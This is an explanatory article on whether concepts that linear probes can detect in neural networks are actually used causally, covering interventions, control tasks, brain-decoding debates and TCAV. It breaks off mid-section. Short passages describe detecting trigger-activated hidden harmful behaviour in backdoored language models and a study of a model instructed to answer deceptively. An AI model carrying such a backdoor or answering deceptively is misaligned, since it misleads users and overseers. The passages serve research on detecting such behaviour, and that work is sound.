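# Linear Detectability and Causal Use of Concepts in Neural Networks

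## What it means to detect a concept and what it means to use it

A concept here is an attribute that people recognise and can name, such as stripes in a photograph or the truth of a sentence. It is linearly detectable in a neural network if a simple classifier, given only numbers from inside the network, can predict clearly better than chance whether a new input has it. The network uses the concept if changing the concept, with everything else held fixed, changes the network's output. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, have often treated detectability as a sign of use, but some detectable concepts have no effect on the output.

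Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, asked how sensitive an image classifier's label "zebra" is to stripes. Someone who studies such a classifier may claim that stripes can be read from a certain layer, or that the network relies on stripes when it answers "zebra". The first claim is about what an observer can work out from the layer's activations, while the second is about what would happen to the answer if the stripes were different.

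### Activations and linear separation

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list, which it passes to the next layer. The list a layer computes for a given input to the network is that layer's activations. One can treat a list of $m$ numbers as a point in $m$-dimensional space. Image networks often arrange a layer's activations in a grid with several channels at each position. Kim and colleagues flatten a grid of width $w$, height $h$ and $c$ channels into one list of $w \times h \times c$ numbers.

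Picking a layer $l$ cuts the network in two. Let $f_l$ stand for everything up to and including that layer, and $h_{l,k}$ for everything after it, as far as the score for class $k$. For a photograph $x$,

$$a = f_l(x), \qquad \text{score}_k(x) = h_{l,k}(a).$$

If class $k$ is "zebra", $f_l$ maps pixels to activations $a$, and $h_{l,k}$ maps those activations to a zebra score. In a plain feedforward network, $h_{l,k}$ receives information about the photograph only through $a$, so stripes can affect the zebra score only through $a$. But $h_{l,k}$ need not depend on every regularity in $a$.

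To look for stripes in the layer, an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, then runs both through $f_l$ to get two sets of points. Kim and colleagues defined some of their concepts with only 30 images from a search engine. The analyst then looks for a weight vector $w$ and a number $b$ such that $w \cdot a + b$ is positive for the striped examples and negative for the others. The points where the expression equals zero form a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and $w$ is perpendicular to it. This classifier, called a linear probe, is a separate model, and training it does not change the network.

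*Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a probe as a function $g$ from a layer's activations $f_l(x)$ to a predicted property $\hat z$, and notes that its performance depends on the probe, the probe's dataset, the network and the network's training data. Performance also depends on how the concept is defined. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white discs were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, while probes for "my disc" and "your disc" reached 99 per cent at the fourth of seven layers. The network and the boards were the same, so a poor score for one version of a concept does not mean that the layer lacks the information. Some concepts also do not lie along a single direction. For example, some language models arrange the days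 of the week in a circle.

### Setting a value instead of observing it

A probe observes activations, while the definition of use speaks of changing something. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator marks the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains it with a barometer. Atmospheric pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm, so anyone who watches the needle can predict the storm, but turning the needle by hand does nothing to the weather. If $X$ is the reading and $Y$ the storm,

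$$P(Y \mid X = x) \neq P(Y), \qquad P(Y \mid do(X = x)) = P(Y).$$

The expression $do(X = x)$ means setting $X$ to $x$, cutting it off from whatever normally determines it, and leaving every other mechanism alone. If $Y$ then changes, $X$ caused the change. A linear probe only observes a network's activations, without intervening on them.

Intervening is easy in a neural network because the analyst can overwrite any number in it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes an intervention that replaces the activations at a chosen layer, written here as $do(a := \tilde a)$, and lets the rest of the computation run as before. Its worked example is refusal, where a language model declines to carry out a request. If certain activations at a layer go along with refusal, an observer can decode refusal from that layer. Replacing those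 activations and finding that the model refuses more or less often shows that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions of the test. It does not show that the analyst has found *the* mechanism of refusal, since other parts of the model might produce the same behaviour.

Published work does not always distinguish the claim that a concept can be detected in a network from the claim that the network uses it. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence behind them. The figure comes from a pilot study and depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use without meaning anything causal. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

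An intervention on a concept must also affect the output only through that concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a drug with no effect of its own, where patients recover because of the placebo effect of receiving treatment. The intervention caused the recovery, but the drug didn't. Blurring a zebra's coat to remove the stripes carries the same risk, because the blur also removes the texture of the fur and softens the outline, and either change might lower the zebra score. This is why the definition of use includes the words "with everything else held fixed".

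### From the scene to the output

The network is only the last part of a longer causal chain:

$$\text{concepts in the scene} \rightarrow \text{image } x \rightarrow \text{activations } a \rightarrow \text{output}.$$

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) presents this chain without the step for activations. An animal's stripes, its outline, the grass, the light and the camera produce the pixels. For a fixed classifier, the pixels determine the output, so concepts in the scene can affect the output only through the image.

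An analyst who has the network can compute the steps from image to activations and from activations to output exactly. Nobody has a complete account of how the world produces photographs, so an edit meant to give "the same photograph without stripes" can only approximate the step from scene to image. Sometimes no such edit exists even in principle because, as Goyal and colleagues point out, one cannot change a concept alone if it excludes another.

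Concepts also occur together. Goyal and colleagues imagine a set of training photographs in which cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8, and a classifier that recognises bicycles without relying on the cars. Editing the cars out of a photograph hardly changes its bicycle score, but when unedited photographs are compared, those with cars tend to have high bicycle scores. Stripes could likewise correlate with the "zebra" score while hardly affecting it, if the network recognised zebras by their outline.

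Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, distinguish a model's prediction from the true attribute it predicts. A photograph causes the network to produce the label "zebra", but it does not cause the animal to be a zebra. Being a zebra comes earlier in the causal chain, as one of the causes of the stripes. Stripes can therefore be excellent evidence that the animal is a zebra even when the network does not use them to produce its label.

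### Two questions about use

"The network uses stripes" can mean two things. One can ask whether stripes in the input affect the output. The test is to compare a photograph $x$ with a counterfactual input $x'$, the same photograph without the stripes, and to look at the difference

$$h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x')).$$

One can also ask whether a particular direction in the activations carries that effect. Take a direction $v$ of length 1, perhaps the weight vector of the stripes probe after rescaling. The number $v \cdot a$ measures how far the activations lie along it. The analyst leaves the photograph alone and sets this number to some value $t$, which means replacing $a$ with

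$$\tilde a = a + (t - v \cdot a)\,v,$$

and then compares $h_{l,k}(a)$ with $h_{l,k}(\tilde a)$. Everything at right angles to $v$ stays as it was.

According to Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, much early interpretability work intervened on inputs, while current work mostly intervenes on parts of the network. They call anything that lies on the causal path between input and output a mediator, and a direction in activation space is one kind. For a mediator $z$ with natural value $z_1$, an alternative value $z_2$ and some measure $m$ of the output, its indirect effect is

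$$m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2)).$$

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) relates this quantity to the effect of changing the input. The change has a total effect on the output, an indirect effect through the chosen internal variables, and a direct effect by other routes. If the chosen variables carry the whole effect, they mediate it completely. In a plain feedforward network, all the activations of a layer together trivially mediate the effect completely. It is a substantial claim that a single direction does so, and a probe's accuracy does not establish it.

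Philosophers draw much the same distinction when asking what it takes for a network to *represent* something. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out criteria that Harding proposed in 2023. The information criterion requires a pattern of activations to carry information about a property. The use criterion also requires the system to use the information in that pattern to do its task. Showing that stripes in the photograph affect the label would not meet the use criterion, because the effect might run through a different pattern. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concludes that standard probing supports only the information criterion and that showing use requires intervening on the activations.

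### A network with two activations

A concept can be detectable in a layer even if the network doesn't use it to compute its output. For example, suppose a layer has two activations, $(a_1, a_2)$. The network sets $a_1$ to 1 if the animal has a horse-like outline and to 0 otherwise, and sets $a_2$ to 1 if the animal has stripes and to 0 otherwise. Its output is $a_1$.

A probe with weight vector $(0, 1)$ and the rule "stripes if $a_2 > \tfrac{1}{2}$" detects stripes perfectly in this layer. But the network does not use stripes, because $a_2$ does not occur in the formula for the output, and changing its value has no effect on the output.

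Stripes and output can still be strongly correlated. For example, among 100 photographs, 45 of the 50 animals with a horse-like outline might have stripes, compared with only 5 of the other 50. If the output is 1 for 45 of the 50 striped animals and 5 of the 50 plain ones, the observed probabilities are $P(\text{output} = 1 \mid a_2 = 1) = 0.9$ and $P(\text{output} = 1 \mid a_2 = 0) = 0.1$. But if someone overwrites $a_2$ in all 100 cases, the output is 1 in 50 of them, whether the new value is 1 or 0.

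Small changes to the wiring can give the question about the input and the question about the direction different answers. The table uses one photograph of an ordinary zebra, with stripes and a horse-like outline. In every version, $a_2$ records the stripes and the same probe is 100 per cent accurate.

| What $a_1$ records | Output | Effect of removing the stripes from the photograph | Effect of setting $a_2$ to 0 |
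|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | $a_1$ | None | None |
| Outline | $a_2$ | Falls from 1 to 0 | Falls from 1 to 0 |
| Stripes | $a_1$ | Falls from 1 to 0 | None |
| Stripes | $a_1 - a_2$ | None | Rises from 0 to 1 |

When both activations record stripes and the output is $a_1$, the network relies on stripes, but the probe has found a copy in $a_2$ that the output does not use. An analyst who tested only $a_2$ would wrongly conclude that stripes do not matter. If the output is instead $a_1 - a_2$, the two copies cancel, so editing the stripes in a photograph does not change the output. Overwriting $a_2$ does change it, but this creates the state $(1, 0)$, which no photograph produces in this network. The result shows how the later part of the network responds to that state, but it is a poor guide to how stripes affect the output in practice.

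Large networks also contain unused information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes reliably recovered linguistic properties from models that could not use those properties for their task. This can happen when a layer still holds leftover information from earlier processing that no later computation uses, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes.

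### Who needs the answer

Detecting a concept is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe language models in which a trigger sets off a hidden harmful behaviour, and linear detectors that separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly (an area under the ROC curve above 99 per cent, where 50 is chance). A monitor like this only has to raise an alarm, so it can use a signal that plays no part in causing the behaviour.

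Someone checking a medical classifier for shortcuts needs to know more than whether a concept can be detected. *ICON decomposition* (2026) names patient sex, signs of disease and imaging artifacts as concepts whose importance an auditor might want to measure, and warns that probe accuracy produces false positives for concepts that merely correlate with the outcome. A scan may reveal the patient's sex, and a layer may preserve that information, but the hospital needs to know whether the diagnosis would change if the sex were different and the disease the same.

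The other common case is a language model's representation of truth. A probe may separate true statements from false ones, but *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets further requirements for calling the representation a belief. Besides being accurate, it should be coherent across related sentences, uniform across topics, and used by the model.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct uses what one truth probe detects when instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke the activations of one layer into 16,384 candidate features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They then ranked the features twice, by alignment with the probe's weight vector and by how strongly the model's preference for "True"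 over "False" responded to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both measures flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equally large set that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent.

The features the probe relied on most had some effect in this model, but most of them had little to do with its answers. The features that did matter did not control whether the model was honest. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 of them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and did not make the model more accurate.

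## Training a linear probe and reading its accuracy

To train a linear probe, an analyst saves one layer's activations for a set of labelled examples, with the network's weights frozen. For a concept with several possible values, such as a word's part of speech, the probe turns an activation vector $a$ into a probability for each value:

$$\hat p = \text{softmax}(Wa + b).$$

The softmax function rescales a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. A more complex classifier can score higher than a linear probe, but *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) warns that such a classifier may infer features the network does not use.

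A probe's accuracy is informative only on held-out examples, which were not used in training. In a space of $m$ dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any $m+1$ points that have no special alignment, whatever their labels. Image layers often have thousands of activations, so a probe trained on 60 photographs could fit random labels perfectly. The held-out set should also contain no near-copies of the training examples. If frames from one video of a zebra fall on both sides of the split, the probe can classify the held-out frames correctly using features specific to that zebra.

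The analyst then needs a baseline to compare the accuracy with. If 90 per cent of the photographs have no stripes, a rule that always answers "no stripes" is right 90 per cent of the time. The analyst can also shuffle the labels and train the probe again. Held-out accuracy should then drop to about the level of guessing, and repeated shuffles show how much it varies by chance. That spread can matter more than the average. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares its probe directions with both shuffled labels and random directions, and scales each comparison by the control's own spread, because the two controls differ more in spread than in mean.

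### Control tasks

Shuffled labels do not catch a probe that memorises words. In English text "the" is nearly always a determiner, so a probe could identify the word from its activations and look up the usual tag, even if the layer contained nothing about grammar as such. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They drew a random tag for each distinct word, out of the 45 in the real task, and kept it for every occurrence of that word. "Cat" might count as a verb throughout. The only way to do well on this control task is to recognise each word and memorise its arbitrary tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as

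$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model that computes activations for each word in a sentence, and compared linear probes with probes that had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. They also tested an untrained version, in which layers with random weights processed ELMo's word vectors.

| Activations | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
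|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

On ELMo's first layer, adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points and accuracy on the memorisation task by more than 20. Probes on the second layer were slightly less accurate but more selective. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to word identity being harder to read from that layer, so ranking layers by accuracy alone can mislead.

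*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* criticizes the design of control tasks because they assign a word like "love" the same tag every time it appears, even though it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best solver of a control task is a pure memoriser, so selectivity compares accuracies on two different kinds of task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity ranked probes wrongly. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.5 per cent on the control task, which made it look like the least selective probe, but the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite. The control task's random tags depend only on word identity, which activations contain, so success on the task does not come from the probe alone.

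Selectivity remains a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* presented it as one in November 2026. It helps rule out the possibility that the probe succeeded by memorising, but it does not show whether the network uses the concept. In the two-activation network described earlier, the stripes probe just reads $a_2$ and has nothing to memorise, yet the network's output does not depend on $a_2$.

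### Networks that had no reason to use the concept

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on data in which a concept never varied, then checked whether a probe could still detect it. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. From a standard collection of 392,702 training pairs, they extracted 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network tell the three answers apart. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They repeated the experiment for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

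The table gives probe accuracy for one of the sentence encoders, a recurrent network that averages its activations over the words. Guessing would score 50 per cent. "Pretrained" means the encoder started from GloVe word vectors, which other researchers had computed from large amounts of text, and "from scratch" means it started from random vectors.

| Concept | Pretrained, concept fixed | Pretrained, concept varied | From scratch, concept fixed | From scratch, concept varied |
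|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.8 | 82.9 | 63.1 | 63.8 |
| Subject number | 78.8 | 79.5 | 69.1 | 68.5 |
| Object number | 75.5 | 76.1 | 63.8 | 63.9 |

Probes detected the concept almost equally well whether or not it could help with the task. The words that carried tense or number were different in the probe's training and test sets, so memorising words does not explain the result.

The experiment has limits. The probe had a hidden layer of 200 units, so it was not linear. An automatic rule sorted the sentences by tense and agreed with the benchmark's labels 89 per cent of the time, so some present-tense sentences were probably included. The experiment also did not test whether changing a sentence's tense would change the network's answer. It shows that training did not reward the network for using tense, which is slightly weaker than showing that tense has no effect.

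Ravichander and colleagues used an artificial task so that they could fully control the data. The network took two strings of letters as input and had to classify whether both began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. The researchers inserted a *c* at a random later position in half of the strings, independently of the correct answer. The network solved the task perfectly, and a classifier trained on its activations detected whether a string contained a *c* with 90.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 50.2 per cent for always guessing the more common case.

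### Why unused information stays

Some of the information a probe detects can come from earlier training. When Ravichander and colleagues trained an encoder on all the ordinary inference pairs, a probe for tense reached 82.5 per cent accuracy with pretrained word vectors and 61.4 per cent with random ones. Much of what the probe detected therefore came from the word vectors, not the inference task. The same caution applies to any network that starts from pretrained weights.

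Networks also preserve information about their input unless something makes them discard it. A probe on ELMo's untrained layers reached 96.3 per cent accuracy on parts of speech because random weights scramble the word vectors without destroying the information in them. In the letter task, nothing in training penalised the network for retaining information about *c*. Smaller encoders solved the task equally well but retained less information about *c*, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the explanation.

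Other unused information is a by-product of earlier computations, which can leave copies where no later step reads them.

### A network that counts objects

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found such copies in a vision transformer. They also found the reverse, activations that were hard to decode but affected the answer. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes a vector, called a token, for each patch at every layer. Tokens exchange information through attention. An extra token, CLS, collects information from the whole image, and the network computes its answer from that token.

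Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer model to count one to ten black shapes in an image, and it made no errors. They then trained linear probes to predict the count from individual tokens. In a separate test, they replaced a token's activations with those from another image (activation patching) to see whether the model's answer changed.

In the middle layers, probes on object tokens recovered the count poorly. But when Huang and Chang replaced a square's token in an image with one object with the same square's token from an image with two, the network answered 2 instead of 1. In the final layers, probes on object tokens were more than 90 per cent accurate, but replacing those tokens had no effect. Probes could read the count from the CLS token by the middle layers, but replacing that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

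The architecture partly explains this. The network computes its answer from the CLS token, so nothing the last layer writes into an object token can affect that answer. Huang and Chang suggest that attention draws on object tokens in the middle layers but no longer does by the last layer, though they call this account preliminary.

Replacing a whole token changes everything stored in it, so the experiment does not show that the faint count signal in the middle layers changed the answer. The token may have carried a partial count. In one test, a token taken from an image with three objects raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. The evidence comes from one network and 20 pairs of images. Still, an analyst who used probe accuracy on the object tokens to find the cause of the answer would have chosen the wrong layers.

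### Networks that match brackets

In bracket matching, the analyst knows exactly which quantities a solution might need. In a string such as ([{}]), each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers to predict the next bracket. They then probed for depth (the number of open brackets) and for the distance between brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. The depth probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth.

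Removing the depth direction from the activations did not reduce accuracy in four harder versions of the task. Removing the two dimensions most closely tied to distance did not reduce it either, while removing two random dimensions lowered it by about 20 percentage points on average. When Sharma and colleagues blocked attention from each closing bracket to its partner, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 97 points, compared with about 1 point when they blocked a random connection.

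A null result at one point in a network does not show that the network makes no use of the concept elsewhere. In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares to set how much weight each token gets. The share of attention going to the correct bracket fell by between 0.78 and 0.89, and they conclude that these directions help to steer attention. Their probes were applied to the output of the final block, and removing a direction there may be too late because attention has already found the matching bracket. However, the query and key test lacks a comparison with random directions, and removing eight random dimensions from the activations had already lowered accuracy by 48 points. The models are also tiny, with two layers and one attention head in each.

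### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists had the same argument about brains. They train linear classifiers on brain scans to tell, for example, which of two patterns a person is looking at. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) gave the name "decoder's dictum" to an assumption behind much of this work, that being able to decode information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a counterpart in machine learning, the strong assumption that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. Some researchers used probe accuracy at successive layers of the language model BERT to argue that it processes grammar before meaning.

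The argument for the dictum is that a linear classifier resembles a neuron. A neuron that receives signals from many others can, roughly speaking, take a weighted sum of them. If a weighted sum is enough to recover the information, the next stage of the brain could recover it too, so the classifier serves as a proxy for how the brain decodes its own signals.

Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" because they use any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain does. Their best example is visual motion. Area V5/MT+ specialises in motion, and most of its cells respond to direction. In the primary visual cortex, V1, fewer than half of the cells are sensitive to motion. Yet one brain-imaging study decoded motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1 and only 65 per cent from V5/MT+. A bias in how the early visual areas respond to direction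 may explain the difference. Restricting the dictum to the most decodable region would therefore wrongly pick V1 over V5/MT+.

Decoding also does not reveal the format of the information. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* decoded the binary form of numbers from features of their decimal form. The two systems write numbers differently, but a systematic mapping connects them.

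Ritchie and colleagues would keep decoding, but they want evidence that connects the geometry of the activity to behaviour. For example, people categorise an object faster when the activity pattern it evokes lies further from the classifier's boundary, as expected if the brain relied on a similar boundary. Ritchie and colleagues consider such results a step forward but not sufficient.

Part of their argument does not carry over to artificial networks. A brain scanner measures blood oxygen in blocks of tissue more than two millimetres wide, so a classifier may exploit patterns that no neuron receives. A probe reads exactly the numbers the network computes. But it can still pick up information the network does not use, because the later layers may give no weight to the combination of activations it found.

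### Harding's criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding considers what further evidence would justify saying that a language model represents a property. Besides the information and use criteria introduced earlier, she requires that the activations be able to misrepresent the property. She provides a test for each criterion.

A successful probe meets the information criterion. To test the use criterion, the analyst changes the activations so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers. The criterion is met if the model's performance then gets worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. If the analyst removes information about whether the subject is singular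 or plural, the split should move towards 50–50. A switch to "was" would also change the output, but it would not count.

Researchers can test whether a model misrepresents a concept by correcting the representation and checking whether the model's output improves. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If the suspicion is right, correcting only the part of speech in the activations should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. That result would explain the error, which a probe's accuracy cannot do.

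Harding presents these tests as ideals, since nobody can try every plausible probe or hold every other property fixed. *Representation in large language models* objects that Harding's criteria tie representation to a particular task, which makes claims about it less general and so less useful as explanations. It also leaves out the misrepresentation criterion, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. Both accounts still require more than a successful probe.

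### What probe accuracy supports

A good probe does establish that a layer contains information about the concept, and its loss gives a minimum amount. Let $Z$ be the concept's value, $H(Z)$ the uncertainty about it before seeing the activations, and $L$ the probe's expected loss on new examples. The information that the activations carry about the concept satisfies

$$I(Z; a) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid a) \geq H(Z) - L.$$

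For a yes-or-no concept that is present half the time, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. If a probe's loss is 0.3 bits, the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about the concept, apart from sampling error.

High probe accuracy shows that the activations carry information about the concept. This is a modest finding, because the input carries at least as much. A network that computes its activations from a photograph cannot add information about the photograph's stripes. An accurate linear probe also shows that the concept can be read from a weighted sum of the activations. The next layer usually begins by taking such sums, so it could pick up the concept in one step, though it need not.

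The result also holds only for inputs like those the analyst tested. In Sharma and colleagues' bracket study, the correlation between predicted and true depth dropped from 0.67 on ordinary sequences to 0.18 on much longer ones.

Low accuracy is hard to interpret too. If a layer contained no information about a concept, nothing downstream could get it from that layer, but a probe can fail even when the information is there. In the letter task, Ravichander and colleagues trained encoders to hide the letter *c* from one classifier, which then did no better than guessing. A new classifier trained on the same activations still detected the letter at least 94 per cent of the time.

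Analysts also use probes to decide where in a network to intervene, since they cannot test every layer for every concept. Harding distinguishes using a probe to locate information from using it as a stand-in for how the rest of the network reads that information. A probe can locate information without reading it the way the network does, so high accuracy is a reason to test a layer, but the test is still necessary.

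## Measuring sensitivity along a concept direction

An accurate probe shows that a layer contains information about stripes, but not whether the later layers respond to that information. Kim and colleagues devised Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) to measure this response. The analyst calculates how the class score would change if the activations moved slightly in the direction of the probe's weight vector.

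### The procedure

The analyst first trains a linear probe for stripes at layer $l$, using striped and random photographs as before. The concept activation vector (CAV), $v$, is the probe's weight vector rescaled to length 1. It points towards the striped side of the boundary.

The analyst then takes photographs of the class in question, zebras, and calculates the conceptual sensitivity of the zebra score for each photograph $x$. With $a = f_l(x)$,

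$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(a + \epsilon v) - h_{l,k}(a)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(a) \cdot v.$$

The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}(a)$ is a list of slopes, one for each activation, and standard software computes it without retraining the network. $S(x)$ is positive if a small step in the striped direction raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs, out of the whole set $X_k$, for which this is so:

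$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

For example, suppose a layer has two activations, the zebra score is their product $a_1 a_2$, and the CAV is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The gradient is $(a_2, a_1)$, so the sensitivity is $S = 0.6a_2 + 0.8a_1$. The table gives the sensitivity for five zebra photographs and the change in each photograph's zebra score after a step of length 2 along $v$.

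| Photograph | Activations | Sensitivity | Change after a step of length 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 6.32 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | 2.6 | 7.12 |
| 3 | (0.5, −1) | −0.2 | 1.52 |
| 4 | (−1, 2) | 0.4 | 2.72 |
| 5 | (−2, 1) | −1.0 | −0.08 |

Three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.6. A TCAV score near 1 means small steps towards stripes raise the zebra score for almost every zebra, and one near 0 usually means they lower it.

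Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even if both are random. To guard against meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues train the probe many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random photographs each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, and discard the concept if it does not. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) reports that the code Kim and colleagues published instead compares the concept's scores with those of CAVs trained on random images.

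### Zebras and stripes

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to the image classifiers GoogLeNet and Inception V3. For the zebra class, they compared striped, dotted and zigzagged textures. Many of their experiments used relative CAVs, which come from training a linear classifier to separate one texture from the others instead of from random photographs.

Among the CAVs that passed the significance test, stripes were always the most important of the three textures. Dots also had a high score at one layer of GoogLeNet, but it varied too much between runs to pass. Schrouff and colleagues later obtained a high score for stripes in a newer network, EfficientNet-B3, and scores of 0.18 for dots and 0.0002 for zigzags.

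Other results also matched expectations, such as the importance of red for fire engines. Some pointed to possible biases, such as the relevance of the concept "female" to the class "apron". In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the TCAV score for one type of aneurysm was fairly high for the mild grade, although doctors associate it with the next grade up. This offers a plausible explanation for a known error, since the network often graded mild cases one level too high.

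### The caption experiment

The zebra result cannot be checked against a correct answer, because nobody knows independently how much GoogLeNet relies on stripes. Kim and colleagues therefore trained four networks whose reliance they could test. They wrote a caption on each photograph of a zebra, a cab or a cucumber, so a network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. Each network had a different noise level, which set how often a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption. With no noise, every caption named the right class, and at a noise level of 0.3, a random word replaced the correct caption 30 per cent of the time.

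They then tested each network on photographs without captions, which it should classify well if it relied on pictures and badly if it relied on captions. To calculate TCAV scores, they trained picture CAVs on each class's photographs and caption CAVs on images with all the pixels outside the caption shuffled.

For cabs, the networks used the picture more than the caption at every noise level, judging by their accuracy without captions, and the picture's TCAV score was high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, and so did the picture's TCAV score.

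This is the strongest evidence for the method. Removing the captions is an intervention on the input, so the accuracy test gives some measure of how much a network uses them, and the TCAV scores agreed with that test across networks that relied on captions to different degrees. The result shows that TCAV can identify which of two very different sources of information a network depends on more.

The evidence is weaker for subtler concepts, because the "picture" concept for cabs is close to the class itself, whereas stripes are only one attribute of a zebra. Good accuracy without captions shows only that a network can classify from the picture alone, and the network might still respond to a caption when there is one. Yang and Kim (2019) add in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* that the experiment gave no quantitative metric for comparing TCAV with other methods.

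Kim and colleagues compared TCAV with saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the output. They asked 50 people to judge from the maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more to a network. The participants were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. However, nobody in the study interpreted TCAV scores, so the study shows a weakness of saliency maps more than a strength of TCAV.

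### What the derivative leaves open

A derivative describes only the effect of a very small step. For photograph 3 in the example, a small step towards stripes lowers the zebra score, but a step of length 2 raises it by 1.52. If the analyst used the longer step, the fraction of photographs with a positive change would be 0.8 instead of 0.6.

The derivative can also be tiny where the concept matters a lot. Suppose a network turns a sum $z$ into a probability with the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, and a step along the CAV raises $z$ by the length of the step. At $z = 6$ the probability is 0.998, and its slope is 0.0025 because the probability is already near its maximum. Removing enough stripes to lower $z$ to −2 would reduce the probability to 0.12. Using $z$ itself as the output avoids the flat part of $\sigma$, but units inside the network can have flat parts too.

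The TCAV score depends only on the sign of the derivative, not its size. Schrouff and colleagues point out that a positive sensitivity may correspond to a rise in probability from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9. If every sensitivity in the table were a thousand times smaller, the score would still be 0.6, and a concept with a tiny positive effect on every zebra image would score 1.

The problem is worst in the last layers. If the rest of the network is linear, so that $h_{l,k}(a) = u \cdot a + c$, the gradient is $u$ for every photograph. All the sensitivities then equal $u \cdot v$, and the TCAV score can only be 1 or 0, however small $u \cdot v$ is. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) observed in *Robust Semantic Interpretability* that scores moved away from the neutral value in layers closer to the output, and they explained it this way. Kim and colleagues had interpreted the scores at late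 layers as showing a more direct influence on the prediction, but a more extreme score there may only mean that less of the network remains after that layer.

Pfau and colleagues propose taking a real step instead. They calculate the change in the class probability,

$$h_{l,k}(a + \alpha v) - h_{l,k}(a),$$

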